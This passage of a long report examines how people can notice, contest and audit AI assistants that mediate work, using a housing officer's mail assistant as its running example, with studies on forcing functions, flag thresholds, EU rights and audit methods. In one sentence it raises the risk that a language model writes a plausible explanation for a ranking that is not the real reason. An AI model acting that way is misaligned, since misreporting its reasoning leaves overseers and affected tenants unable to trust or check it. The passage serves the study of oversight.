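| Training | People open urgent messages first | They also open short, easy ones first |
| Testing | An accurate summary is a good one | An accurate summary can leave out a child's asthma |
| Input in use | The email contains everything relevant | The building's history of damp is in another database |
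| Use of the output | Ruth uses summaries to decide what to read | She answers tenants from the summaries |
| Updates | The assistant behaves as it did last month | The company has changed the model |

Finally, the designers decide which seams to show. They choose those that help users act on the AI's output, give users grounds for rejecting it, or let users adapt it to their own purposes. They can hide the rest. In the study, the researchers told participants to treat space on the card that displays the seams as valuable.

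The designers of Ruth's assistant might put a note reading "Long message: the summary may miss points near the end" beside any message of more than 200 words. The note would give Ruth a reason to open the message and would justify moving it up the list. She could also let the assistant sort the short messages and read the long ones herself in order of arrival. The designers could leave out the fact that people open easy messages first, because Ruth couldn't do much with it on a busy morning, but the manager who buys the assistant ought to know it.

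This note is more useful than a general warning that AI summaries leave things out, because it appears only beside some messages and suggests where to look. But the evidence for the method is limited. Ehsan and colleagues had 43 AI practitioners and users work through the loan scenario in sessions of about an hour, and found that the method helped them foresee harms and trace the causes. Nobody used the resulting designs to decide on loans, so the study can't show that seeing seams leads to better decisions.

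The method also depends on someone anticipating the failure. A team that never thought of tenants who mention illness in their last paragraph would not write the note. The "user" in the study was the loan officer, not the applicant, so Ahmed doesn't see a card, and neither would Ruth's tenant.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Ruth could ignore the note about long messages. Some designers go further and make people think before they can continue. Psychologists call these interventions cognitive forcing functions. Medicine has used them for years, for example in checklists and in "time-outs" when doctors reconsider a diagnosis.

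Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it picked the wrong ingredient to remove a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, which required them to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

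| Choosing which ingredient to remove | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, which is following the AI when it is wrong. But when the AI was wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. Deciding first was not significantly better than waiting or clicking a button.

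Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, the averages imply that people's accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%:

0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 72% = 56%

0.25 × 27% + 0.75 × 67% ≈ 57%.

This drop is only an inference from rounded averages and could be due to chance. If it is real, however, it matters a great deal how often the AI is wrong. Forcing people to think gained 19 percentage points on the questions the AI got wrong and lost 5 on the others. For an AI that is wrong only 5% of the time, the net effect would be

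0.05 × 19 − 0.95 × 5 ≈ −3.8 points.

Friction that was roughly harmless with a poor assistant would then make people worse off with a good one, unless designers could limit it to cases where the AI was likely to be wrong.

The evidence is mixed for Buçinca and colleagues' further claim that people disliked the designs that worked best. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but there were no statistically significant differences in how much they trusted the AI or whether they wanted to use it often. Across all the designs, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, which is another reason not to judge a design by user satisfaction.

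### Friction and language models

More recent experiments have added friction to advice from language models. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to solve logic problems from a law school admissions test and to estimate how many beans were in a jar. Everyone answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some got the advice with a disclaimer, some with its uncertain words highlighted, and some as reasoning from which they had to work out the answer.

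These additions reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people rely less on the advice in general, even when it was right. Only the disclaimer made people better at telling good advice from bad, and only on the logic problems. Having to work out the answer took significantly more time, and people liked the highlighting less than plain advice. Because everyone decided first, the experiment can't show whether deciding first helps. But deciding first wasn't enough to make people good judges of the advice, since they tended to gain more confidence when they had wrongly followed or rejected it.

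The benefit of starting without AI may depend on how much time people have. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, had 393 people read conflicting documents about a local decision and write an essay defending a choice. People had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none. The table shows average essay scores.

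| Time allowed | Chatbot early | Chatbot throughout | Chatbot late | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who got the chatbot late did significantly worse than those who had it from the start. With 30 minutes the order reversed, although no single difference between the 30-minute groups was statistically significant. Late access had one clear advantage over no chatbot, in that people wrote less one-sided essays. This is encouraging for someone writing a considered report, but Ruth, with a full inbox, is more like the people who had 10 minutes.

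The kind of thinking a design asks for may also matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, a third had to do both, and a fourth got no prompt. The assumptions group accepted faulty work significantly less often than the what-if group, but not significantly less often than the group with no prompt.

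A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. It put the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group at less than half those in the group with no prompt. But it also reversed which tasks people found harder, so it may have counted wrong answers as right ones. If so, the assumptions prompt worked better than the first analysis suggests. The prompt also didn't measurably add to the effort of the tasks. People rated the combination of both prompts as the most helpful, although it was no better at preventing over-reliance.

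People also find ways around friction. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write short texts with six deliberately awkward chatbots. One made users draft their own answer before it replied. Another required prompts of at least 20 words and returned about half as many words as the user had typed. One participant got around this by typing strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. A third complained that writing 100 words to get 50 was "not a good trade-off".

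All six chatbots increased workload compared with an ordinary one, and on average people took longer with each of them than when they wrote without AI. They also felt more strongly that the text was their own. Chen and Gero count this as a benefit, and it probably is for a student. But it could be a drawback for oversight, because people who used slanted autocomplete also felt that the ideas were theirs. The chatbot that made people draft an answer first increased this sense of ownership without significantly improving their memory of what they had written. If Ruth had to type a few words before seeing the assistant's draft, she might become even surer that the six-week wait was her own decision.

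These four experiments all used GPT-4o, which is well behind current models. If newer assistants make fewer mistakes, friction on every answer becomes harder to justify. Friction can also fail where the stakes are high. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. AI recommendations biased their judgements, and none of the three forcing designs tested reduced that bias.

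*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most remedies for over-reliance were designed for separate decisions, whereas people use built-in writing tools to work without interruption. To decide before seeing a mail assistant's summary, Ruth would have to read the message, and then she wouldn't need the summary. Deciding first makes more sense for draft replies. She could read a tenant's message and mark it "routine" or "urgent" before the draft appeared, though doing this for every message would take too long.

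### Quiet but open to inspection

An assistant may not need to interrupt anyone if people can easily check what it has done. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* for AI that "sits quietly inside existing tools and workflows", takes defined inputs and produces outputs that users can inspect and verify. They mainly criticize chatbots, which they think give people a single confident answer and hide the alternatives. They prefer tools with sliders, editable rules and links to sources. Users should be able to see the data behind a recommendation, the options the system considered and how certain it is.

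This proposal need not conflict with seamful design. One aims for quiet and the other draws attention to the machinery, but a quiet tool can still be easy to inspect. A spreadsheet is quiet, and anyone who doubts a total can click on the cell and read the formula. A chatbot can be talkative and still give no usable account of why it recommended one book over another. Ruth's assistant is both quiet and hard to inspect, and its maker could make it easier to inspect without making it any louder.

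For example, clicking on a summary could open the tenant's message with the sentences that the summary left out shaded in yellow, so the last paragraph, about the asthma, would stand out. A button could put the list back in order of arrival. Neither would interrupt Ruth, and both would make checking quicker. That matters because, in five experiments cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided.

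However, the proposal assumes that people deliberately call on a tool for a particular purpose. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues argue that this keeps users in control because they choose the inputs and still do the surrounding work themselves. But users don't choose an ambient assistant's inputs message by message, and whatever arrives in the inbox is too broad a category to count as a defined input.

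It may also be hard to explain accurately why the assistant ranked a message nineteenth. A rule such as "messages that mention illness go first" is easy to display, but a language model's ranking may not follow any rule that people could read. The model could write a plausible reason that isn't the real one. The association could reasonably prefer a cruder ranking that follows published rules, at least for repair requests.

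Even perfect inspection tools help only if Ruth uses them, and nothing in the summary gave her a reason to click. A quiet assistant still needs a way to get her attention occasionally.

### Two cases in two hundred

Suppose Ruth's assistant produces 200 rankings, summaries, drafts and reminders a day, and 2 of them deserve her attention. If it flags all 200, only 1% of the flags are useful.

Now suppose the assistant has a detector for cases that deserve attention. Its sensitivity, the share of these cases that it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of the other cases that it correctly leaves alone, is 95%. On an average day it produces

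0.90 × 2 = 1.8 useful flags

0.05 × 198 = 9.9 false alarms.

That makes about 12 flags, of which about 15% (1.8 ÷ 11.7) are useful. The detector sounds excellent, but most of its flags are wrong because the cases that matter are so rare.

Moving a threshold makes most detectors stricter or more lenient. A lenient setting misses less but raises more false alarms. The best setting depends on how many flags Ruth will check, as the table shows with invented figures. The last two columns assume she picks flags at random.

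| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags a day | Useful | Cases caught if she checks up to 10 | Cases caught if she checks up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 100% | 0% | 200 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Lenient | 99% | 80% | 42 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Middle | 90% | 95% | 12 | 15% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Strict | 60% | 99% | 3 | 38% | 1.2 | 1.1 |

If Ruth checks ten flags a day, the middle setting catches the most cases. If she checks only three, the strict setting catches more than twice as many as the middle one, even though its detector misses 40% of all cases. Designers therefore have to be selective about what they flag. Each extra flag takes Ruth's attention away from the others, and repeated false alarms may lead her to check fewer flags.

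Setting the threshold also means judging whose interests matter. At the middle setting, Ruth has to check about six or seven flags to find one useful one. If each check takes a minute, it is surely worth six or seven minutes to learn about a child's asthma, but probably not to learn that a summary omitted somebody's thanks. The company is likely to hear from Ruth if false alarms waste her time, but unlikely to hear from the tenants who are harmed when the detector misses something. If it sets the threshold alone, it will therefore be tempted to flag too few cases.

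The housing association is better placed to decide, since it employs Ruth and is responsible for the homes. It could choose a lenient setting for messages that might concern someone's health and switch off flags for meeting reminders. It should also ask tenants, because they know best the harm a missed message can do.

A more basic difficulty is that the detector has to catch what the assistant missed. If the same model writes the summaries and decides which ones need a second look, it may miss the asthma both times, since a model that had identified the asthma as important would presumably have included it in the summary. A separate and much simpler check could do better, such as a rule that flags any message mentioning illness when its summary doesn't. The rule would raise some false alarms, for example when a tenant writes that they are "sick of waiting", but it wouldn't rely on the model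 to identify what is important.

### Who would pay for friction?

Companies usually sell AI by promising less effort. Someone Ehsan and colleagues consulted recalled a vice president at a financial technology firm boasting that customers "won't even have to think about it". A company that makes its assistant slower or more insistent risks losing customers to a rival that doesn't, and customers notice the delay much more easily than the mistakes it prevents.

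Companies add checks when customers are likely to complain about mistakes. Muse asks before it buys anything, and a customer who received an unwanted sofa would certainly complain. People are much less likely to complain about a message that was ranked too low for them to see, so companies would have more reason to add checks to their rankings if somebody measured the errors and penalized them for those errors.

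Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues suggest that governments, schools and health services use their purchasing rules to demand AI that is transparent and fits into existing work. A housing association could refuse to buy a mail assistant unless it shows what each summary left out and lets the association set the threshold for flags. Unlike someone choosing an app for personal use, the association has to deal with the consequences when a repair goes wrong. It might still choose the cheapest product that clears the inbox, particularly if it judges staff by how quickly they reply.

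Companies could also let people choose when to have friction. Several participants in Chen and Gero's study wanted to turn it on for some tasks and off for others, and a student might gladly use a chatbot that asks questions instead of answering them. A company would lose few customers by offering this choice. But Ruth would be choosing for tenants who bear most of the risk, and she would be most tempted to turn the checks off on her busiest days. Her employer could let her adjust how the flags look and when they appear, but keep the health and safety flags on.

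Some useful changes need not annoy anyone. Shading the sentences that a summary left out saves time for people who click and doesn't delay anyone else. A company could advertise that as a feature. An assistant that made Ruth stop and think twelve times a day would be much harder to sell, so a buyer's contract would matter most for changes of that kind.

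## What would make AI mediation open to challenge?

Even with well-chosen flags, Ruth will sometimes miss a message like the one about the damp wall. The tenant then has the strongest reason to seek a correction. Whether he can get one depends on contestability, which requires more than an address for complaints.

### What a challenge needs

Most people think of a challenge as an appeal made after a decision. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 responses to the Australian government's draft principles for ethical AI, from companies, universities, community groups and others. Most respondents proposed procedures already used to challenge human decisions, such as internal reviews, ombudsmen and courts.

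The legal scholar Marco Almada thinks appeals alone come too late. In *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), he argues that people may lack the information they need to appeal, and that a human reviewer may bring new biases. He therefore wants designers to plan for challenges at every stage of a system's life, which he calls "contestability by design". *Designing for Contestation* (2021) quotes his minimum standard, that a system should "allow users and third parties to effectively seek human intervention". Including third parties matters for Ruth's tenant, who has never used her assistant.

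Professionals can also challenge a system while they work with it. *Shaping Our Tools* (Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli, 2019) argues for designs that keep doctors engaged with the software that advises them. Ruth could do something similar by dragging a message up the list and telling the assistant why, which would correct the mistake before it hurt anyone. But she can dispute only the rankings she looks at, so the tenant still needs a way to complain.

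Lyons and colleagues use the responses to set out the order of a challenge. With a record added, because a reviewer needs something to examine, it has six requirements:

1. The affected person knows that AI played a part.
2. Somebody has kept a record of what the system did.
3. The person gets a reason specific enough to dispute.
4. There is a clear way to ask for a review.
5. The reviewer has the power to change the outcome.
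6. The person gets a remedy, such as a new decision or compensation.

People can drop out at every step. If 80% of those who reached each step got past it, the share who obtained a remedy would be

0.8⁶ ≈ 26%.

If only 1% of people got past the first step, perfecting the other five could never help more than that 1%.

Some of these steps can be formally adopted and still achieve little. Lyons and colleagues warn that an organisation could word its explanations to discourage people from complaining. A human reviewer may simply repeat the software's recommendation. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), therefore recommends checking whether the reviewer has the authority, competence and capacity to decide, and acts with diligence and independence.

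### Three European rights and their triggers

European law gives people several rights of this kind, each of which applies under different conditions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, the AI Act covers AI systems, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms. The last column of the table assumes that Ruth's housing association is in Dublin.

| Right | Trigger | What the person can get | Would it help the tenant? |
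|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a way to contest the decision | Doubtful: Ruth sent the reply |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a listed high-risk AI system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person thinks harm their health, safety or fundamental rights | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably not: ranking repairs is unlikely to be high-risk |
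| DSA complaint procedures | A platform removes or restricts content or an account, or leaves up content that someone has reported | An internal complaint, then review by an outside body | No: a landlord's inbox is not an online platform |

The word "solely" in Article 22 causes much of the difficulty. Almada asked in 2019 whether the right to human intervention should cover only decisions with no human involvement, or all decisions that automated processing effectively shapes. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice moved towards the broader view when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The tenant's lawyer could argue that Ruth relied on the assistant just as heavily, because she changed one word and never opened the tenant's message. The lawyer would then have to show a significant effect. A six-week wait in a damp bedroom might count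 for a child with asthma, but having an email ranked nineteenth in a list almost certainly wouldn't.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to stop treating it as a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise among member states appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks can't start until the European Parliament has settled its own.

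Article 86 suits an assistant like Ruth's better in one respect, because it also covers decisions that people make with AI's help. It is less clear when people can start to use it. The law firm guide *Digital Omnibus AI*, from SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the AI Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the rules for the listed high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and access to essential services, now start on 2 December 2027. Because Article 86 applies to decisions involving those systems, organisations may argue that nobody can invoke it before then.

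### How often people complain and how often they win

The EU's Digital Services Act offers the best evidence of how people use a right to challenge, because platforms have to report the results. In the law's first two years, users appealed 165 million content moderation decisions through platforms' internal procedures, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million (European Commission, *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*, 2026).

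The success rate of complaints varies widely between services. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome. The figure was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. People who want a platform to take something down can fare much worse. In *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a question to the Commission, the member of the European Parliament Arimont (2026) cites an investigation by the organisation HateAid into reports of illegal content. HateAid's internal complaints succeeded 24% of the time in 2024 but only 7.2% in 2025.

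Most decisions go unchallenged. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counts 3.71 billion statements of reasons, the notices explaining platforms' moderation decisions, over 180 days. Google Search logged another 17.8 million complaints without disclosing the outcomes, so a rough rate of complaint is

(45.3 million + 17.8 million) ÷ 3,715 million ≈ 1.7%.

This only indicates scale, because the two counts cover different periods and sets of platforms, and some complaints concern content that a platform left up. The reversal rate also can't be applied to the decisions nobody appealed, many of which presumably removed spam. But some people with good grounds for an appeal surely give up. *Designing for Contestation* describes a survey of social media users by Myers West in which 245 hadn't appealed, some because they didn't know how and others because they expected no response.

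Very few people take a dispute to an outside body. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the same half-year, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints with a known outcome. Platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) suggests a less flattering explanation, that users often win because the platform hasn't sent the content in dispute. The centre, one of these outside bodies, made 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026 and found for the user in 88% of them, but 72% of all its decisions were default decisions made for that reason. In the cases it could examine, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. If Maynard's total includes many default decisions, it also reflects missing records more than the merits of people's cases.

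Users who win may get nothing because the centre's decisions don't bind platforms, and the centre still doesn't receive consistent information about whether platforms comply. The process works worst for account suspensions. Of more than 5,000 requests for review within its remit, the centre received the relevant content and reached a decision in fewer than 150.

### One unread email

The tenant with the damp bedroom doesn't know there is anything to challenge, and at nearly every step he is in a weaker position than somebody who can't log in to an account and so knows something has happened.

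| Requirement | Suspended account | Tenant's unread email |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The user is locked out and should get a notice | The reply sounds like Ruth |
| Record | The platform often fails to supply the post | The email survives, but the ranking may not |
| Reason | The platform names the rule it applied | "The standard wait is six weeks" |
| Channel | An internal complaint, then an outside body | The landlord's ordinary complaints procedure |
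| Reviewer with power | The platform can restore the account | A manager can send a surveyor, but may be unable to change the assistant |
| Remedy | The user gets the account back | The wall gets an earlier visit, but the next long message still sinks |

The tenant could still get his wall repaired without knowing anything about AI. If he phoned to complain about the six-week wait and mentioned his daughter's asthma, a sensible manager would send someone round. A strength of ordinary complaints procedures is that they deal with the outcome and don't require anyone to identify its cause. But the manager would probably conclude that Ruth had been careless, and the assistant would go on ranking long messages low.

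Even if the tenant suspected the assistant, he would have trouble finding a decision to contest. The assistant ranked his message, shortened it and drafted a reply, and Ruth pressed send. Each step looks minor, and none on its own is the decision to make him wait six weeks. If the assistant had filed his message among the newsletters, he might have received no reply and so had no outcome to appeal.

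His case is also unusually serious. Suppose the association receives 6,000 repair requests a year, and the assistant delays the 1,500 longest requests by two days each. Together the tenants lose 3,000 days, but hardly any of them would spend an evening appealing a two-day delay. A right that applies only to significant decisions does not cover this kind of harm, although a landlord who saw the total would probably want to prevent it.

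### Controls that work without an appeal

The DSA also contains a right that suits continuous influence better. The European Commission's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms* explains that platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must let people turn off personalised recommendations. A user doesn't have to identify a bad recommendation or prove harm, and one choice affects everything the platform recommends afterwards. The Commission names TikTok, Facebook and Instagram as offering the option but doesn't say how many people use it. Similar controls could help with assistants too, though some take more work than others.

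An activity log requires the least daily effort, because nobody has to read it until something goes wrong. In the tenant's case, it would need to record the message's position in the list, the summary, the draft and the version of the model that produced them. It would also have to last longer than the six-week wait, or the evidence might disappear before he had reason to complain. The default decisions at Appeals Centre Europe show how little a reviewer can do without such material. They don't show that people will find errors by browsing a log, and Ruth has no more time to read one than to read her mail. The association would have to pay for storage and stop managers from using the log to monitor her.

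Undo works best for mistakes that somebody sees quickly. Ruth could restore a message she found in the wrong folder with one click, but she can't unsend the reply or give the tenant back six weeks. The nearly 50 million reversals under the DSA show that organisations can correct decisions at scale, but a post about Saturday's concert is little use if it reappears on Monday. Undo relies on people to notice mistakes in time, so it is a poor remedy for selections that nobody notices.

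Side-by-side alternatives can show a user that there was a choice. The assistant might offer Ruth one draft that quotes the six-week wait and another that asks whether anyone in the home is ill. However, she would have to read twice as much, and the comparison may not protect her. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, writers could compare the AI's paragraph with their own, and they usually still chose the AI's. If both of Ruth's drafts came from the same faulty summary, neither would mention the asthma. Alternatives would help more with the ranking, where she could switch to order of arrival and see what had moved.

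Ruth could also set ranking rules herself, such as "messages that mention illness go first". Lyons and colleagues cite research systems that let people correct recommendations by adjusting ratings or adding tags, but these involved low-stakes choices, so they offer limited guidance on complaints about damp bedrooms. Someone has to write the rules and anticipate the difficult cases, but the daily effort after that is small. Published rules would also help the tenant, because he could point out that his message mentioned asthma and was still ranked nineteenth. He would need to show only that the association had broken its own rule, rather than prove that a vague tendency in the software had harmed him.

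An off switch works only if it stays off after an update and leaves the rest of the mail program working. Existing products give little reassurance. Snapchat's assistant, for example, could not be removed. Even with a good switch, Ruth must choose between all of the assistant's help and none of it, unless she can turn off the summaries and keep the spelling corrections. The tenant has no switch, but the association could add a box to its repair form that lets him ask for a person to read his whole message. If nearly everyone ticked it, the association would save less time but would learn what its tenants thought of the summaries.

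### Complaining together

A group can challenge a pattern that isn't worth any one member's time. Several respondents in Lyons and colleagues' study wanted class actions because an AI system may harm people for belonging to a particular group. Class actions also spread the work and expense, which matters because the people with the least time and money are often the least able to appeal.

Lyons and colleagues describe an Australian case in which individual appeals failed to fix a system. For four years, the government used automated matching of welfare payments and tax returns to raise debts against recipients. It sent letters pressing people to prove that they owed nothing, although the law required the government to prove that they did. Some people appealed to a tribunal and won, but the system, known as "robo-debt", kept running. The government conceded that the system was unlawful and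 agreed to refund the money only after a class action.

That case shows what a collective challenge can achieve, but its conditions were unusually favourable. Everyone affected had received a letter demanding money, so they knew they had a grievance and could recognise one another. Ruth's tenants have received only polite replies. A tenants' association could ask its members for their original messages and the dates of their repairs, then present the landlord with the pattern instead of 1,500 separate complaints. The organisers would do most of the work, and most tenants would only have to forward an email. The remedy could be a change to the ranking for everyone, including people who never complained.

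Outside bodies can help to find such patterns in individual disputes. Appeals Centre Europe examined cases in which platforms had left up content reported as hate speech, and disagreed with the platforms in 70% of them. It has contributed evidence from its disputes to a European report on systemic risks. Since March 2026 it has also accepted disputes about demotion, in which a platform leaves a post up but makes it harder to find. Of all these procedures, this is the closest to the tenant's problem, but somebody still has to realise that a post has lost its audience and submit a complaint.

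A complaints procedure can become an excuse for leaving a system alone. Lyons and colleagues cite a warning from the AI Now Institute, a research group, that governments have resisted reform by claiming that ordinary appeals are enough to correct any errors. If tenants don't know that the assistant exists, they won't complain about it, however badly it ranks their messages. Ruth's employer could then truthfully say that no tenant has ever complained about it.

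## What can auditors detect that users cannot?

Auditors can investigate without waiting for a complaint, and by averaging across a large group of people, they can detect an influence too small for any one person to notice.

### A shift of two points

Suppose housing officers score repair requests for urgency from 0 to 100, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation (a measure of how much the scores vary) of 20. Suppose also that an assistant's summaries lower the scores by 2 points on average, a tenth of a standard deviation. Ruth gives the damp wall 60 when she would otherwise have given it 62. Her scores probably vary by more than that between quiet and busy mornings.

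An auditor could detect the shift by randomly giving some officers the summaries and others the full messages, asking each officer to score one request, and comparing the two groups' average scores. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of finding a shift in either direction when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real shift (80% power).

With *n* people in each group, chance alone typically separates the averages by √(2/*n*) standard deviations, a quantity called the standard error. The auditor counts a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true shift has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. A shift of *d* standard deviations therefore requires

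*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*².

Reliably detecting a shift of 0.1 requires about 1,570 people per group, while a shift of 0.5 requires about 63. The first autocomplete experiment by Jakesch and colleagues had roughly 500 people per group, enough to detect the effects of about 0.2 that they found but too few to detect 0.1 reliably.

Ruth couldn't infer the smaller shift from her own experience. She never sees the score she would have given without the summary, and comparing scores with a colleague would hardly help. If she randomly picked one officer with summaries and one without, the officer without them would give the higher score only about 53% of the time.

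A user could experiment on herself by switching the assistant off on alternate days and scoring one comparable request a day. If the assistant shifted her scores by a tenth of their day-to-day standard deviation, she would need 3,140 working days, or about 14 years, to detect it. A shift of half a standard deviation would take 126 working days, so a very patient user might detect a large influence.

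A two-point difference can still matter to tenants. Suppose the association sends a surveyor the same day for any request that scores above 80. If the scores follow a bell curve, 15.9% of requests qualify without the summaries and 13.6% with them. At 6,000 requests a year, the summaries would lead to about 140 fewer same-day visits.

### Five ways to audit an assistant

Outside auditors can rarely run such an experiment on a real product, but they have several other methods, each of which depends on a different kind of access.

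| Method | What it can establish | Access it needs | How personalisation and memory weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired prompts | Whether changing one detail, such as a surname, changes the output | An ordinary account | A new account may behave unlike one the assistant has known for a year |
| Simulated accounts | Whether different histories lead to different output | Many accounts that the company doesn't block | Invented histories are thinner than real ones |
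| Donated user data | What real people saw and did | Users' consent | Each person's history differs, so causes are hard to separate |
| Randomised groups without the feature | Whether the assistant changed what people think or do | Usually cooperation from the company or an employer | Opposite effects on different users can cancel out |
| Logs and system instructions | What the system received, what it was supposed to do and what it produced | The company's permission or a legal order | Nobody can reproduce a result without the memory the assistant had at the time |

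*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) used paired prompts to study the AI summaries that Google puts above its search results. The researchers worded 157 questions about pregnancy and baby care in neutral, positive and negative ways. For example, they asked "Can infants have juice?", then whether juice was safe for infants, and whether it was unsafe. They found that the code of a results page sometimes contained an AI Overview that Google didn't display, so a parent looking at the page couldn't have known it existed.

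An assistant's memory can spoil a paired test. If an auditor sends Ruth's assistant the same repair request under two surnames, the assistant may treat the second as a duplicate of the first. To avoid this, the auditor would need two identical copies of her inbox, one for each request.

"Sock puppets" are accounts that researchers control. According to *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), sock puppets cost less than studies of human users and allow more controlled comparisons, but those that follow fixed rules behave too predictably. The paper proposes letting AI agents run the accounts instead, which should make them more varied. An agent playing a housing officer would still need years of believable mail before an assistant could adapt to it.

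Donated data avoids this problem. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed the Google searches of a panel of users and found that people clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of visits to AI Overviews. This suggests that few people use the citations to check a summary, though many may have wanted only a quick answer. Volunteers who share their browsing may also differ from everyone else. Ruth's consent alone wouldn't be enough, because her tenants wrote the messages, some of which describe illnesses.

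Randomised groups give the best evidence of influence, and an employer could create them by giving an assistant to a random half of its new staff. Without randomisation, researchers may find a comparison group by accident. In a check for *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), researchers typed the titles of 1,000 Reddit posts into Google by hand. Google returned 475 AI Overviews, none of which cited Reddit posts marked as unsafe for work. The parts of Reddit with that label could therefore be compared with the parts Google does summarise, although the two differ in many other ways.

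Personalised effects can also cancel out. If an assistant raises half the officers' urgency scores by 6 points and lowers the other half's by 6, the average doesn't change. An auditor could find the two effects by comparing groups of officers chosen in advance, but would need a large enough sample in each.

Logs can locate a fault that the other methods only detect. If the mail program cut off the end of long messages before passing them to the AI model, the model never received the sentence about the asthma. A better model wouldn't fix that, and only someone who could see the model's input would know. System instructions show only how the developers asked the model to behave.

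### The same shopping question, three times

In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (September 2026), Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues audited the shopping advice that AI systems give. They took 117 product questions that people had typed to chatbots and asked each one three times on ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search, and through the ChatGPT and Gemini APIs, the connections that software developers use. Their 1,755 attempts produced 1,536 responses. The table covers answers from the consumer versions.

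| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Called a product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Overlap in products when asked again | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Overlap in cited websites when asked again | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

The first two rows cover only answers that recommended something. Overlap is the number of items that appear in both answers divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five products score 0.11 if they share one product and 0.25 if they share two.

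ChatGPT was therefore the most likely to name a favourite and the least likely to recommend the same products again. A user who reads "my pick right now is" and a phone's name can't tell that asking again a couple of hours later might produce mostly different phones. The true overlap is somewhat higher than the table shows, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Inconsistent advice isn't necessarily biased, since several phones may be equally good.

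The audit also suggests that results from APIs, which auditors often use because they are easier to automate, may not match what users see. When the researchers sent the same question to a chatbot's website and its API moments apart, the overlap in cited websites averaged only 0.12 for ChatGPT and 0.15 for Gemini. Repeated answers on the same chatbot's website overlapped much more, so chance variation can't easily explain the difference. ChatGPT's API cited manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus more often than its website did, and technology magazines less often. An auditor who tested only the API could have criticised ChatGPT for relying on manufacturers' pages that its users saw less often.

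The API showed that ChatGPT's search returned an average of 37 pages for each answer, and the answer cited about three. A shopper using the website sees only the cited pages and can't ask why the others were left out.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used the chatbots without logging in and started each session with no history. This made the answers easier to compare, but the results can't show what ChatGPT recommends to someone whose budget and past purchases it remembers.

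### When a model suspects a test

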